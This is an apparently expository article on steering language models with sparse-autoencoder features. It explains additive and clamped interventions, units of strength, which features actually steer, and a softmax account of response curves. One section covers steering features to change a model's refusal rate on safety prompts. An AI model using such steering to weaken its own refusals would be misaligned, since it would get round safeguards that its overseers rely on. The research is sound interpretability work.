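# Steering a language model with one sparse-autoencoder feature: graded control, monotonicity, range and calibration

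## What is a sparse-autoencoder feature, and how does one steer with it?

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering its internal activity while it runs, without changing the prompt or the model's weights. A researcher picks one direction in that activity that seems to correspond to a concept, such as a landmark, a tone of voice or an error in computer code, and makes it stronger or weaker while the model produces text. The direction comes from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild the model's activity from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry is a feature. The researcher also chooses the steering strength. This report covers whether more strength reliably gives more of the behaviour, how much more it gives, and how strong the steering can be before the text becomes incoherent.

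### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling procedure picks one, which is added to the text, and the model repeats the computation. A steered model's output therefore becomes part of its input, so even a small change early in a response changes the input for every later token.

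Inside the model each token has a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this vector as a "residual stream": each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back. In the notation of *CircuitSteer* (2026),

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

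where $h_l$ is the vector on its way into layer $l$. The term $F_l$ covers both halves of the layer: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (the MLP), which processes each token separately.

This additive structure makes steering easy to carry out. A vector added at layer 20 stays in the stream for every later layer to read, unless one of those layers cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads clear out what earlier layers wrote. Because attention carries information forward, adding the vector at the prompt's tokens also affects the tokens the model generates later.

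### From activations to features

Single neurons are poor candidates for steering because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so it stores them as directions that overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

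It has two halves. The encoder computes an activation for each feature $i$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from the activations:

$$f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = b_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(h)\, d_i$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number $f_i(h)$ is the feature's activation on that token, and the vector $d_i$ is its decoder direction. Training minimises

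$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(h)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activation, so most features are exactly zero on most tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used this version on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized production model at the time. Other SAEs enforce sparsity differently. For example, those in Gemma Scope, an open collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, set an activation to zero unless it passes a learned threshold.

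The reconstruction is never perfect. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Sonnet's middle layer, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, is in an error term, $e = h - \hat h$, which any steering method has to handle.

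Each feature also has two vectors, an encoder vector $w_i$ that detects the feature and a decoder vector $d_i$ that writes it into the activity. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue for treating the decoder vector as the feature's actual representation, because a good detector may also have to compensate for other signals in the activity. Steering pushes the activity along $d_i$, so evidence about what activates a feature is only indirect evidence about how steering with it will affect the text.

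Training produces numbered features without names, so they have to be labeled afterward. The procedure in Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, published in September 2024, is fairly typical. Goodfire, an interpretability company, collected passages that activate each feature, both weakly and strongly, and asked Claude what they had in common. It then scored each label by how well it distinguished a passage that activates the feature from one that does not. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade about 1,000 activations for each of several features. The strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included similar bridges and other monuments.

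None of that grading measures what the feature causes. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports a feature that was labelled "AI self-disclaimer" on the basis of its top passages. At one strength, steering along its direction replaced the disclaimer with the voice of a contemplative philosopher. A label is a reasonable first guess about what steering with a feature will do, but someone still has to test it by steering and reading the output.

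### Adding and clamping

The simpler intervention is additive steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here $d$ is the decoder direction of the chosen feature and $\alpha$ is the strength. The same vector goes in at every steered token, whatever the feature was doing there. (The effect of a given $\alpha$ also depends on the length of $d$ and the typical size of $h$, which is a matter of units.)

Clamping sets the feature's activation to a fixed value $c$. Templeton and colleagues split $h$ into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, change one activation inside the reconstruction, and put the error back untouched. Every other term cancels. The old contribution $f(h)\,d$ leaves, the new contribution $c\,d$ enters, and the result is

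$$h' = h + (c - f(h))\,d$$

Clamping is therefore addition with a strength that changes from token to token. Keeping the error term is important because, without it, a run that changed no feature would still differ from the normal model by everything the SAE failed to capture.

To compare adding with clamping, suppose the stream has only two dimensions, the decoder direction is $d = (0.6, 0.8)$, which has length 1, and the feature already has activation 4 on a token with $h = (5, 1)$. Adding with $\alpha = 6$ gives $(8.6, 5.8)$ and raises the amount of the feature in the vector from 4 to 10. Clamping to $c = 6$ adds only the missing 2 units and gives $(6.2, 2.6)$. The next table repeats the arithmetic for a token where the feature is off and for one where it is already very active.

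| Activation before | Shift when adding 6 | Amount after adding | Shift when clamping to 6 | Amount after clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +6 | 6 | +6 | 6 |
| 4 | +6 | 10 | +2 | 6 |
| 9 | +6 | 15 | −3 | 6 |

Addition shifts the stream by a fixed amount, whereas clamping sets the feature's activation to a fixed value. In the last row the clamp weakens the feature, which is probably not what someone who chose a "high" value intended. Setting $\alpha = 0$ leaves the model unchanged, but setting $c = 0$ switches the feature off wherever it would have been active. If the activation varies between tokens, no single $c$ reproduces the unsteered model. Both methods also allow negative values, which the encoder never outputs and which push the stream along $-d$.

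"Level" here means the amount of $d$ in the SAE's decomposition. Re-encoding the edited vector would not in general return 6, because $w$ and $d$ are separate vectors.

Implementations also differ in which tokens they modify. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp the feature on every token, including the beginning-of-sequence token. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add their vector across the prompt and the response, while *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) describes addition only during generation. Two experiments with the same nominal strength can therefore be quite different interventions. Whether adding or clamping works better is an empirical question, and the answer depends largely on how much each damages the text.

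### Golden Gate Claude

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues used an early version of the method on a one-layer model that was far too weak for its behaviour to be of interest in itself. They prompted it with the numbers from 1 to 10, fixed a feature for Arabic script at its highest observed value, and sampled continuations to check that the feature had the effect its label implied.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (21 May 2024) extended the technique to a production model, Claude 3 Sonnet. When Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. A feature for errors in code had an effect at both positive and negative values. The model invented an error message for correct code when the feature was clamped to 3 times its maximum. When the feature was clamped to minus 5 times its maximum on code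 with a real bug, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

The same week, Anthropic put a steered model online for 24 hours. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model, when asked how to spend $10, recommended driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car longing to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The announcement stresses that this was done without a system prompt or fine-tuning, but does not give the steering strength.

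Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, explained the demo as adding a bridge vector to the model's representation of every word, while the paper describes clamping. The difference hardly matters at this strength. If the activation lies between zero and its observed maximum, a clamp at 10 times the maximum shifts the stream by 9 to 10 times that maximum on every token, which is close to a constant. With a clamp at the maximum itself, the shift could be anything from zero to the maximum. The choice of method therefore matters most at low settings, which a user of a dial would presumably want.

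The paper also makes some preliminary remarks on range. Interesting results typically required values outside the range the feature reached on ordinary text. The authors suspect this is because they changed one feature alone, when several related ones would normally be active together. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the maximum, and the strength needed varied by feature. At around 100 times the maximum, in either direction, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. The steering examples compare an unsteered output with an output at one chosen strength, so they are good evidence that the direction has a causal effect but weak evidence that the effect is graded.

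In November 2025, dlouapre, who built an Eiffel Tower version of the demo on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, knew of no earlier public reproduction and warned that reproducing the demo was harder than it looks.

### The promise of a dial

The clearest statement of the idea comes from a company that sold it. In November 2024, Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* put the case in a heading: "Feature space is continuous while prompting is discrete". A developer who wants shorter answers can write "be concise" in the prompt or leave it out, the argument goes, whereas a conciseness feature can take any strength. A chart of mean response length at different strengths accompanies the claim. The post goes on to imagine users moving sliders for their communication preferences, or turning up a classical-music feature by 30%. (Goodfire has since deprecated its SAE demo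 and API, as of February 2026.)

The contrast with prompting is overstated, since a prompt can ask for 50 words or for 200. More importantly, although $\alpha$ can be varied continuously, whether the behaviour at 3.7 falls between the behaviour at 3 and at 4 depends on the model. Goodfire had already given a reason for caution two months earlier, when it reported that some features responded reliably to intervention while others that looked very similar did little or nothing.

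Reading a few outputs is not enough to tell whether stronger steering produces more of the same property. Anthropic's *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering* shows one model's answers at increasing steering strengths. Without steering, the answer uses both "he" and "she". At factor 5 it discusses gender dynamics in nursing, and at factor 12 the shortage of men in elementary teaching. The answers clearly differ, but it is hard to say whether the one at factor 12 has more of whatever the one at factor 5 has.

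Measuring the effect of steering requires a behaviour score, a number for how much of the target behaviour the outputs contain. The score can be a simple rate. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), which steers with vectors that do not come from an SAE, uses the share of sycophantic answers, those that side with the user regardless of merit. For behaviours that are harder to count, researchers use a judge model, a second language model that grades each output. In *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet grade behaviours such as talking like a pirate from 0 to 10. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, GPT-5.1 compared steered with unsteered text on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no difference.

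It helps to keep text quality out of this number. In AxBench, the benchmark Jørgensen and Hansen use, a judge grades each output 0, 1 or 2 on whether the concept is present, whether the text is fluent and whether it follows the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. This is sensible for ranking methods, but it is less suited to studying graded control, because a drop in the score could mean either that the concept faded or that the text became less fluent.

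Plotting the behaviour score against strength gives the response curve. With $n$ responses at strength $\alpha$, and $s$ for the grade of one response $y_k$,

$$S(\alpha) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s\big(y_k(\alpha)\big)$$

A larger coefficient may not produce a stronger effect. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that for persona vectors, which again are not SAE features, trait scores rise at small coefficients, peak at low to moderate ones and then decline, while coherence falls throughout.

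To be a usable control, a feature needs a consistent direction of response, a useful range, and a known relation between steering strength and result. For Goodfire's conciseness feature, a consistent direction would mean that increasing the strength never makes the average answer longer. A useful range would mean that answers get substantially shorter while remaining good. With a known relation, a developer who wants answers to average 80 words could look up the strength to use and get close to that average on new prompts.

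## How is steering strength measured, and which features respond to it?

Researchers measure steering strength in at least three units. The simplest is the raw coefficient, the $\alpha$ in $h + \alpha d$. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* uses $\alpha = 5$ for every feature. If the decoder direction $d$ has length 1, this moves the residual stream by a distance of 5. How large a change that is depends on the norm (length) of the residual-stream vector, which differs enormously between models. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the mean norm at the layer they steered in each of three models and chose their coefficients accordingly. The last two columns of the table convert coefficients into fractions of that norm.

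| Model | Mean norm | Largest coefficient in the main single-feature sweep | As a share of the norm | A coefficient of 5, as a share of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1577 | 1000 | 63% | 0.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 772 | 400 | 52% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35 | 10 | 29% | 14% |

A coefficient of 400 adds a vector about half as long as the existing activation in Gemma, but in Llama it would add one eleven times as long. "Strength 5" in two papers may therefore refer to very different amounts of steering relative to the activation.

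The second unit is the feature's own maximum activation. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, write the intervention as

$$h' = h + k\,m_f\,d$$

where $m_f$ is, for example, the largest activation observed for the feature and $k$ is the steering factor. Templeton and colleagues used the same unit for their Golden Gate Bridge feature. The advantage is that $k = 1$ has a meaning: it adds as much of the feature as the strongest example in the texts someone searched. The drawback is that features have different maxima. Suppose one feature in Gemma-2-2B has a maximum of 20 and another a maximum of 120 (both numbers are invented). At $k = 5$ the first adds 100, or 13% of the norm, and the second adds 600, or 78%.

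"Maximum activation" is also ambiguous. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) multiply their steering factor by the largest activation of any feature on the current input, not by the steered feature's own highest recorded activation, so a factor of 10 in their experiments is not equivalent to a factor of 10 in Wang's.

The third unit is a fraction of the activation's norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), whose vectors do not come from an SAE, uses each token's own norm, so that $h' = h + \alpha\|h\|\hat v$, where $\hat v$ has length 1. It tries values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) uses SAE features and one average norm for the whole layer, measured on a standard set of instructions, and starts at 0.4. The best strength in dlouapre's Eiffel Tower study was similar, about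 half the layer's norm. A rule for moving a strength from one model to another is also based on rescaling by the size of the activations.

Converting between the units is simple when a paper reports enough. With $r$ for the fraction of the norm,

$$r = \frac{\alpha\,\|d\|}{\|h\|} = \frac{k\,m_f\,\|d\|}{\|h\|}$$

Many papers leave out at least one of these quantities. For steering methods that rotate the activation or blend it with another one, strength is an angle or a mixing weight, so there is no coefficient to convert.

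### What a push does to the vector

The fraction of the norm is the most useful of the three for working out how far steering distorts the residual stream. Let $d$ have length 1, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between $d$ and $h$. The law of cosines gives the length of the steered vector:

$$\|h'\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \alpha^2 + 2\alpha\|h\|\cos\varphi$$

Dividing by $\|h\|^2$ gives the change in length, and the dot product of $h$ and $h'$ gives the angle $\theta$ through which the vector turns:

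$$\frac{\|h'\|}{\|h\|} = \sqrt{1 + 2r\cos\varphi + r^2}, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{1 + r\cos\varphi}{\sqrt{1 + 2r\cos\varphi + r^2}}$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, so $\cos\varphi = 0$ is a reasonable first guess. The length then grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, and $\tan\theta = r$. A push of half the vector's norm turns it by 27 degrees, and a push equal to the norm turns it by 45. The turn probably matters more than the extra length, because each half of a later layer rescales the vector to a standard size before using it.

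It is easy to use the wrong norm in this calculation. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen3-1.7B with a coefficient of −1000. With the mean norm of 1577, $r$ is 0.63 (the sign makes no difference when the vectors are perpendicular), so the length should grow by a factor of 1.18 and the cosine should be 0.84. They measured 1.57 and 0.64. They attribute the difference to response tokens having a lower norm than the prompt average, about 840. With that norm, $r$ is 1.19 and the predictions are 1.55 and 0.64, close to the measured values.

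The explanation does not quite fit their description of the measured ratio as an average over prompt tokens. A few prompt tokens with very large norms could also explain the gap, because they would raise the mean well above the typical norm. Either way, a push that looked like 63% of the norm was closer to 120%. Scaling the push to each token's norm avoids this problem.

Measuring steering strength as a fraction of the norm makes the sizes of two interventions comparable, but their effects can still differ with direction. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Llama-3.1-8B with one feature and with random directions, all at strength −17.9, on ordinary tasks such as writing a recipe. The feature produced broken text in 3 of 24 responses and reduced the variety of words to 0.27 of its normal level. The random directions produced no broken text in 120 responses and kept variety at 0.90, although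 they lengthened the vector slightly more.

### Features that track a behaviour without controlling it

Some features have little useful effect at any strength. Neither term in the SAE's training loss refers to what the model writes, so a feature can detect a topic well but have almost no influence on whether the model brings it up.

Arad and colleagues measured the two roles separately. They began with the logit lens, which passes a decoder direction through the model's final normalisation and output matrix to see which tokens it favours, and kept the top 20. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steered with a factor of 10. They then took the listed token that ranked highest in the model's predictions and weighted its probability $p$ by its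 rank $\rho$ in a vocabulary of size $|V|$:

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{\rho}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Among 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. A layer-8 feature that activates on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at medium strength had no visible effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as though continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it at a suitable strength produced a coherent sentence that mentioned hair.

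Choosing features by output score improved steering. Outputs contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 listed tokens without filtering and 1.1 to 1.4 with only the highest-scoring features. This test is somewhat circular, because the score and the outcome count the same tokens. AxBench is a better check because a judge model grades the outputs. The reported two- to threefold gain on AxBench is relative to the benchmark's published SAE scores, which Arad and colleagues' unfiltered features had already beaten. Compared with those unfiltered features, filtering raised the score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Plain prompting scored about 1.07. These results are all from Gemma 2, and an output score measured at one strength doesn't show whether the effect is graded.

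A clear label is also a weak guide to how well a feature steers. Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how interpretable their features were with how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, so in about 65% of pairs the more interpretable SAE also steered better. They then picked features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by 52.5% on average over selection by output score, and among the selected features the link with interpretability disappeared. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered with 100 features at once and found that some sets with randomly chosen members beat the 100 features that ranked highest on activation statistics. They suspect that SAEs split one concept across several similar features,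 some of which rank low even though they steer well.

A feature's correlation with an outcome and its steering effect on that outcome can have opposite signs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied four models on tasks such as naming a country's capital or adding two numbers. For each task, they fitted a line across ordinary prompts to predict the log-probability of the correct answer from how far the model's activity pointed along a feature's direction. They took the ten features with the steepest slopes and steered with each by a small amount at the last token of the prompt. The typical slope was 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. The slope and the steering effect had opposite signs for 50% of feature–task pairs in GPT-2, 43% in Gemma-2-2B, 21% in Gemma-2-9B and 40% in Llama-3.1-8B.

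These percentages are weaker evidence than they look because the slopes are very noisy. In a simulation by Guo and colleagues, about 48% of pairs had opposite signs even when slope and effect were truly equal. The 80 pairs in which both quantities differed significantly from zero give stronger evidence. Of these, 22 had opposite signs, none of them in Gemma-2-9B. The reversal is therefore real for some features, but these results don't justify expecting it for half of them.

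A small example from the same paper shows how a number can be strongly associated with a model's answer without controlling it. Suppose two numbers in the model's activity always rise and fall together, but only the second affects the answer. A line fitted to the first number predicts the answer perfectly. Steering changes only the first number, so the answer stays the same.

The model's gradient is a much better guide, because it measures how the output responds to a tiny push in a given direction. Computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. In Guo and colleagues' small-step test, the gradient predicted the correct sign for all 380 steep-slope pairs. When they added one maximum activation, the sign was still correct for at least 93% of the pairs. At five maximum activations, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for 39% to 60% of them, depending on the model.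 A developer can therefore use the gradient to predict which way a feature will initially move the output, but it is unreliable at the strengths people often use.

### Monotonic activation and monotonic effect

"Monotonic" has two meanings in this literature, and they are easiest to confuse in *MoRFI*. Dimakopoulos and colleagues studied why language models hallucinate more after training on facts they did not already know. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven versions of a question-answering dataset, in which 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% of the facts were new to the model. Accuracy on test questions fell as the share of new facts rose.

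They then looked for features whose average activation rose or fell consistently along this sequence of models. To qualify, a feature had to pass two trend tests (Spearman's rank correlation and Mann–Kendall) and be among the 1,000 most changed features in all 1,000 random resamplings of the questions. For each direction of change, between 160 and 713 features qualified, about 0.5 to 2.2% of the dictionary.

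Here, the feature's activation is monotonic in the share of new facts in the training data, measured without any steering. A monotonic steering effect would mean that the behaviour score never falls as steering strength increases in one fixed model. A feature's activation might rise at every step of the training sequence even though steering with the feature does nothing, or helps at one strength and does harm at twice that strength.

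Dimakopoulos and colleagues tested steering separately. They steered the model trained only on new facts with each candidate feature at 0.4 of the layer's norm, kept the 40 that improved accuracy most, and searched for the best strength for each. Steering with single features recovered a substantial part of the lost accuracy, and 72 to 87% of the recovered answers were ones that a model fine-tuned only on known facts also got right. This is good evidence that some of the selected features have a causal effect, but it doesn't show that the response is monotonic. Searching for a best strength makes sense only if increasing the strength doesn't always improve accuracy.

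### How much strength does a feature need?

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, put a number on how easily a feature responds. With $B(\alpha, f)$ for the share of prompts the model refuses when steered with feature $f$, they define

$$\alpha^*(f) = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha, f) - B(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

The measure is the smallest strength that raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points. The tests used strengths of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 on 100 safety-related prompts. The choice of features favoured a positive result, because they activated more often on such prompts than on neutral text and had a measurable effect on the model's output in a separate check.

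Khan and colleagues wanted to predict $\alpha^*$ from the SAE's weights, without running the model. Their main predictor was crowding, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and its 50 nearest neighbours in the dictionary. The last column below gives the rank correlation between crowding and $\alpha^*$ among the features that reached the threshold. A negative correlation means that more crowded features tended to need less strength.

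| Model and layer | Depth in the model | Features tested | Never reached the threshold | Median $\alpha^*$ | Correlation with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 (16k dictionary) | 77% | 100 | 12% | 3 | −0.288 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 (65k dictionary) | 77% | 100 | 11% | 3 | −0.435 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | 85% | 100 | 27% | 3 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 48% | 75 | 3% | 3 | −0.546 |
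| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | 86% | 100 | 46% | 5 | −0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 47% | 300 | 0% | 5 | −0.188 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 72% | 300 | 0% | 5 | −0.220 |

The proposed explanation is that steering along one feature's decoder direction also steers along similar directions. If two decoder directions have cosine similarity $c$, adding $\alpha$ of the first adds roughly $\alpha c$ of the second. When the neighbours also promote refusal, the effects add up. In Gemma-2-9B at layer 20, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with a "refusal direction" as those of hard-to-steer features. However, that direction is the average of the selected features, so a feature with many similar neighbours would tend to score higher on this measure even if the explanation were wrong. If the explanation is right, "steering a single feature" is least accurate as a description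 for the features that respond most readily.

Crowding can rank features by $\alpha^*$, but it predicts the actual value poorly. When Khan and colleagues tried to predict $\alpha^*$ for features left out of the fit, their model explained at most 7% of the variation. This is partly because the grid was coarse, with most features in the smaller model assigned a value of 2, 3 or 5. The pattern also did not hold in Qwen3-8B, where crowding had no relation to $\alpha^*$ among the features that responded, and the features that never responded tended to be more crowded.

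At layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, 92% of the way through the model, so much of the text broke down that the results were unusable. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the layer's activation norm, about 188 compared with 75 at layer 22, which they say made the same grid of strengths 2.5 times as forceful. But their formula uses a raw coefficient, so a larger norm should make a given strength relatively weaker. Their explanation works only if the strength was multiplied by the norm, which leaves the unit of $\alpha^*$ unclear.

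The refusal measure, which searches for phrases such as "I cannot", found only 57.5% of the refusals identified by an independent judge, although 97.9% of those it flagged were genuine. At strength 20 it agreed with the judge only half the time. Khan and colleagues conclude that their $\alpha^*$ values are probably too high. The values could also be too low, because a feature that only made soft refusals explicit would appear to increase refusals.

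Reaching the threshold shows only that a feature can add 10 points at some tested strength. The effect may differ at the next strength. When Khan and colleagues repeated the analysis with other thresholds for the 65k dictionary, only 3% of features failed to add 5 points, but 30% failed to add 20. The change in refusals at strength 1 correlated only modestly with $\alpha^*$ (−0.339), less strongly than crowding did (−0.435).

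## What shape should the response to steering have in theory?

The smallest steering strength that raises a refusal rate by 10 percentage points locates only one point on the response curve. For the simplest behaviour, the choice of the next token, a few lines of algebra give the whole curve, including the conditions under which it reverses direction.

### When the curve rises and when it falls

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The simplest assumption about steering is that every logit follows a straight line as the strength grows. With $\ell_z$ for the unsteered logit of token $z$ and $s(z)$ for the slope of its line (not the grade of a response, as before),

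$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{e^{\ell_z + \alpha s(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{\ell_{z'} + \alpha s(z')}}$$

If the steered vector went straight into the model's output matrix, $s(z)$ would be the dot product of the steering direction with the token's row of that matrix, which is roughly what the logit lens computes. This ignores every layer in between, but *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that, across five models, a similar logit-lens measure correlates at 0.86 to 0.91 with how steerable a concept is. Only differences between slopes matter, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

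Differentiating the formula gives

$$\frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z\,\big(s(z) - \bar s\big), \qquad \bar s = \sum_{z'} p_{z'}\, s(z')$$

A token gains probability while its slope is above the current average slope $\bar s$, and loses it afterwards. Now let $P$ be the total probability of a set of target tokens. Write $\bar s_{\text{in}}$ for the average slope inside the set and $\bar s_{\text{out}}$ for the average outside it, each weighted by the current probabilities. Summing over the target tokens gives $dP/d\alpha = P(\bar s_{\text{in}} - \bar s)$. Since $\bar s = P\bar s_{\text{in}} + (1-P)\bar s_{\text{out}}$, this becomes

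$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\big(\bar s_{\text{in}} - \bar s_{\text{out}}\big)$$

The factor $P(1-P)$ produces the S-shape. It is close to zero when the target is very rare or almost certain, and peaks at one quarter when $P$ is one half. If the gap between the two averages stayed constant, the curve would be exactly logistic, and the log-odds $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$ would be a straight line.

$P$ rises while the average slope inside the target set is larger than the average outside it, and starts to fall at the strength where the outside average becomes larger. Both averages grow with $\alpha$, because steering shifts probability toward the tokens with the largest slopes within each group. If every target token has a larger slope than every other token, the outside average always stays smaller and $P$ never falls. If the token with the largest slope in the vocabulary is outside the target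 set, $P$ must eventually fall toward zero, however unlikely that token was before steering.

### An example with four tokens

Suppose the target tokens are A, with logit $0 + 2\alpha$, and B, with logit $2 + \alpha$. The only other token is C, whose logit stays at 3. The last two columns of the table include a fourth token, D, which is also off-target and has logit $-6 + 3\alpha$.

| Strength | A | B | C | A + B | A + B with D present | D |
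|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without D, the target total climbs from 0.29 to 0.96 between strengths 0 and 3. B alone peaks at 0.45 at strength 1.5, where the average slope reaches B's own slope of 1, and returns to its starting value by strength 3. A behaviour score that counted only B would rise and then fall, while one that counted both words would follow an S-shaped curve, so whether a response is monotonic can depend on what the experimenter counts.

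D starts with a probability below one in 10,000, so nobody inspecting the unsteered model would notice it. With D present, the target total peaks at 0.93 near strength 3.1, where the average slope of C and D has risen to 1.75, the same as that of A and B. The total then falls to 0.50 by strength 6 and 0.12 by strength 8. A sweep that stopped at strength 3 would look like an ordinary S-curve approaching its ceiling.

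### Slopes from a difference-of-means vector

In this example the slopes are arbitrary. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, derive them from the way the steering vector is made. They do so for a much simplified language model:

- The vocabulary splits into equal, non-overlapping groups of tokens, one group per concept, and each context contains tokens from only one group.
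- A token $z$ has probability $a_z$ after a context of its own concept and a lower probability $b_z$ after any other context.
- The model has no attention, no stack of layers and no normalisation. It stores one freely chosen vector per context and multiplies it by an output matrix to get the logits.
- Training has succeeded perfectly, so the unsteered model reproduces the probabilities in its training data.

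The steering vector is a difference-of-means vector: the average over $q$ contexts of the target concept minus the average over $q$ other contexts. Adding $\alpha$ times this vector then gives exactly the straight-line logits above, with slope

$$M(z) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in +} \log p(z \mid c_i) - \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i \in -} \log p(z \mid c_i)$$

where $+$ stands for the target contexts and $-$ for the others. In words, the slope is the token's average log-probability after target contexts minus its average after the contrasting ones. For a target token this equals $\log(a_z/b_z)$, so a token ten times as likely after target contexts has a slope of 2.3. For any other token the slope is zero, or negative if the token's own concept occurs among the contrasting contexts.

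All target tokens therefore have positive slopes, and no other token does. This separation prevents the curve from turning back, and D, an off-target token with slope 3, violates it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the separation can fail if the probabilities $a_z$ and $b_z$ vary freely from context to context, and they suggest treating it as the real assumption behind the main theorems.

Their first theorem shows how each token's probability changes as steering strength increases. It rises to one peak and then declines, except that tokens with the largest slope keep rising and those with the smallest keep falling. Off-target tokens peak at lower strengths than target tokens. There may therefore be a range of strengths where target tokens are still becoming more likely while off-target tokens are becoming less likely, before a handful of tokens take up all the probability. Where each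 peak falls depends on the context, so the best strength for one prompt may not be the best for another.

The second theorem covers the total probability of the target concept, which always rises with $\alpha$. Rewritten for the total instead of the paper's average over tokens, it reads

$$P(\alpha) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \tanh\left(\frac{\nu(\alpha) + r}{2}\right)\right], \qquad \nu(\alpha) = \int_0^{\alpha} \big(\bar s_{\text{in}} - \bar s_{\text{out}}\big)\,dt$$

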